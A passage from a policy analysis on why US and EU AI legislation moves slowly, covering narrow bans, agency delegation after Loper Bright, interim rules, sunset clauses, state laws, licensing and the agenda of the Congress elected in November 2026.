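| EU high-risk duties | April 2021 | August 1, 2024 | Originally from August 2, 2026; now from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |

The American law took 11 months to reach the president and 23 months to bind platforms. During those 23 months ChatGPT, which had mostly answered questions, gained the ability to shop. The EU's ban on nudification apps was much faster. European legislators added it to the AI Act after a scandal in early 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of women and children. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect in December.

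The ban also benefited from a deadline. Many of the high-risk duties would have started on August 2, 2026, before the technical standards companies needed were ready. Legislators who wanted to postpone the duties had to finish the Omnibus by then, and it came into force six days before that date. Under the new dates, listed in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), some of the duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

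These cases suggest that narrow prohibitions move faster than broad duties. A ban on a type of image needs no technical standard, but companies need a good deal of explanation before they can comply with a duty to manage the risks of hiring software. Colorado similarly passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and then postponed its start from February to June 2026.

The subject of these bans may have mattered more to their passage than their narrowness did. On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the broader AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, as Axios (2024) reported. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law within ten months. The broader bill expired, and in September 2026 Klobuchar and Senate Majority Leader John Thune were still working on a successor and had not released its text. The two bills shared a committee and a leading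 sponsor, Klobuchar, so their subjects probably explain the different outcomes.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was meant to help sympathetic victims, had the First Lady's support and faced almost no organised opposition in Congress, although some civil liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful material. Kennedy's kill switch bill was also fairly narrow, but it failed on its first day. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but didn't become law because the House never voted on it. Narrowness seems to help mainly by leaving fewer people with a reason to object. Three or four cases can't settle the matter, but they give little reason to expect Congress to pass rules on personal agents easily. A mandatory spending cap is simple to explain, but there is no organised campaign for it by or for people who overpaid for things such as flights.

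### Letting an agency fill in the details

Congress could shorten later delays by passing a general law once and letting an agency update the rules under it. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The rules would be due 90 days after enactment.

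The Supreme Court made this approach riskier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Court said Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, in which case judges check whether the agency stayed within that power.

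A law that tells an agency to decide which models count as "covered" should therefore be fairly safe in court, and much safer than one that regulates "advanced AI" without saying who defines it. The first court to interpret that phrase might fix its meaning for years, whereas before *Loper Bright* an agency could have changed its reading as models improved. The ruling gives Congress a reason to write the delegation explicitly. This takes only a sentence or two, though members may find it harder to agree on how much power to hand over.

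Delegation can also just move the delay from Congress to an agency. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. Ninety days would be very fast by that standard, and agencies often miss their deadlines. Until the agency issued the rule, companies might have a duty that nobody had defined.

Congress can avoid that gap with an *interim standard*, a simple rule in the statute that applies until an agency replaces it. For personal agents, the statute could require an enforceable spending limit from the first day and leave the technical format to NIST. An agency can sometimes issue an interim rule itself. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued one on advanced AI chips, 18 days after The New York Times reported on a suspected Chinese intelligence asset's relationship with the chief executive of the chipmaker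 Nvidia (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department moved that quickly partly because export-control law lets it skip the usual comment period.

That law has worked poorly for safety. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department acted within weeks, but it had to treat a security flaw as an export problem because export control was the power it had. Congress could give officials a more suitable emergency power before they next need one, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

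### Expiry dates, state laws and licences

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless Congress renews it. Legislators who worry about making a bad rule permanent may accept a temporary one, so a sunset clause can help a bill pass. But its effect depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. The June draft's ban on state development laws would have lapsed after three years, giving companies a reason to return to Congress and bargain. If a safety duty had a sunset clause, companies could wait for it to expire. In the autumn of 2025, a cybersecurity law that encouraged companies to share information about attacks expired for several weeks, although members of both parties wanted to renew it. A safer design would require a review after three years but keep the duty in force until Congress changes it.

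States often move faster than Congress. California's frontier AI law took effect on January 1, 2026, about 15 months after the governor vetoed a broader version. In September 2026, the governor signed 13 child online safety bills on one day and 13 AI bills on another, as Lau and colleagues reported. One party controls the state's government, and the state's legislative calendar sets deadlines for decisions. After the November elections, Democrats took full control of six more state governments, so more AI laws are likely in 2027.

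A large state can in effect set a national rule, since a company may find it easier to change a product everywhere than to make a separate version for California. Conflicting state laws can also push companies to support a federal one. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu has asked the industry whether it would prefer one set of rules or 50. State action is probably the quickest way to get some binding rules on agents. States are less suited to using emergency powers over a frontier model, because they have no intelligence agencies and can't easily stop a company's work elsewhere.

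Licensing before release would instead deal with the lag by making products wait for the government. If officials had taken 90 days to review each new model, starting when its developer was ready to release it, Astra would have reached the public on December 2 instead of September 3. OpenAI had released a newer version by then, but under licensing that version would have had to wait too. If every update needed a separate licence, officials would soon have a long queue, which could delay security fixes.

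The delay would be worth accepting for a model that could cause an irreversible disaster, but hard to justify for a personal agent whose worst likely error is a bad purchase that the seller can refund. Licensing only the riskiest models and applying standing rules to everything else would keep the queue for licences short. But Congress would have to pass the licensing law first, so licensing can't shorten the current delay.

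### What January will change

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will have 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues report that, in an NBC exit poll, AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters. The new majorities can schedule hearings and votes that Republican leaders refused. Even if every Democrat agrees, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. Two Republicans, Hawley and Kennedy, already have safety bills, so 60 votes looks achievable for some proposals.

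A veto would be much harder to overcome. With every member voting, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) thinks this pressure could produce light-touch rules that Trump would sign. He might sign a bill that made parts of the White House accord binding, but almost certainly not the Sanders–Casar ban.

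Incoming leaders have promised less on AI than the election result might suggest. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, pointed to Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts on AI. In October he declined to rule out a special House committee on AI, which Lieu has privately proposed. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against new select panels to protect their own authority. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

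Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed modelling a joint AI committee on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. A joint committee could build expertise and stop several committees from fighting over the same bill. But it would take time to set up, and unless Congress let it approve legislation, its proposals would still have to go through the existing committees. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, can start sooner because it is only a group of interested members. Newsweek reports that it aims to build agreement between the parties, but a caucus cannot approve bills.

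The clearest commitments so far concern investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Jeffries promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Subpoenas don't need the president's signature, so Congress can start investigating in January. It could learn a good deal about AI companies this way, but an investigation doesn't impose a safety duty on them.

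| Status in early December 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| In force | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Passed by the House only | KIDS Act; data centre energy bill |
| Introduced, with no vote in either full chamber | Sanders–Casar ban; FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill; GUARD Act; AI LEAD Act; AI AGENT Act; Stop Rogue AI Act |
| Fast passage blocked by one senator | AI Emergency Button Act; AI Risk Management and Security Act |
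| Draft, outline or framework | SAFE AI Act; CLAIM Act; Cantwell's framework; a new outline from Trahan that would let states go further than Congress |
| Promised or under negotiation | Casar's "skinny bill"; Lieu's bill on testing, auditing and disclosure; Thune and Klobuchar's bill |

Every item below the first row of the table expires on January 3 or is not yet a bill. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It would have a better chance as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Some members are already trying to add stricter chip controls to that bill.

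Reintroducing the bills in January need not take long, because sponsors can reuse their texts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act went from its second introduction to the president's signature in four months, but the Senate had already passed it once. Neither chamber has passed any of the frontier safety bills. If the FRONTIER Act took 11 months, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did from first introduction to signature, Trump could sign it in December 2027. Its licensed audits would begin about 18 months later, in mid-2029, under the next president.
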